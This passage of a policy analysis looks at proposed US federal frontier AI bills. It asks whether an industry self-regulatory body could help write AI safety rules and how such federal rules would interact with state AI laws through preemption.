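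As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills has an industry body draft rules, and their sponsors have campaigned against the idea. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) gives social media as an example of what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. Both statements, like the September letter to the Senate, apply more to pure self-regulation than to co-regulation. But a sponsor who has made them will find it hard to vote for anything called a FINRA for AI, so a full self-regulatory organization looks unlikely in the next Congress.

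Industry could still draft rules under these bills. The SAFE draft would let CAISI make companies "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and then "adhere" to them. Having companies write the limits and the government enforce them would be close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. MONITOR's licensing system already has the strict default, since a developer cannot release its model without approval. The regulator could ask each applicant for a full safety case and turn the best ones into a common rule.

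A 1995 federal law also directs agencies to use technical standards from private bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. A Commerce regulator could therefore invite an industry body to propose the virus test, then revise the proposal as it saw fit and adopt it as a government rule. This raises few constitutional problems, because the regulator makes the law. Membership of the body would not need to be compulsory, but developers would still need antitrust protection for some of their discussions.

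The FRONTIER Act offers industry an easier but riskier way to shape the rules. Under the July version, a developer's safety framework has to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices, subject to minimum requirements from the regulator. If the developers' association decided what was widely accepted, it would in effect write part of the law without the line-by-line approval that FINRA's rules need. Congress could prevent this by letting the regulator reject an industry practice before any framework relied on it.

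### Where state laws fit

Companies have wanted a federal law mainly to replace state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June OpenAI proposed that Congress copy these laws into federal law and bar states from regulating the same area, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". A House draft that month would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but met resistance, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the act could displace all three states' frontier laws.

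The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It barred states from imposing new requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but left in place laws of general application and laws that protect children. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

An industry body makes the question harder because its rules can override state law even when Congress has not said they do. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that arbitration rules written by FINRA's predecessor and approved by the SEC overrode California's ethics standards for arbitrators. A developer could make the same argument about an AI rule. If California required companies to shut off a jailbroken function within 12 hours and the federal rule allowed 24, a company could obey both by acting within 12.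 But a company could not obey both if California made it publish its test prompts and the federal rule made it keep them secret, so the federal rule would override the state law.

The statute should specify in advance when states may set their own rules. Congress did this for the electric grid in 2005. States may act on reliability as long as they do not contradict a federal standard, and New York may require greater reliability within its borders if this does not reduce reliability elsewhere. For AI, a federal minimum that states may exceed would suit incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties. It would work less well for tests before release, since a developer cannot easily sell a different model in each state.

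Under those tests, the federal rule could replace state requirements one subject at a time, and only once it was in force. A blanket three-year ban on state requirements would cover six milestones on the illustrative calendar, and states could not act even if the industry body missed all six. If the virus rule instead replaced state biology tests on the day it took effect, developers who wanted a single national standard would have a reason to finish it. California's SB 53 already allows a small version of this by letting the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own.
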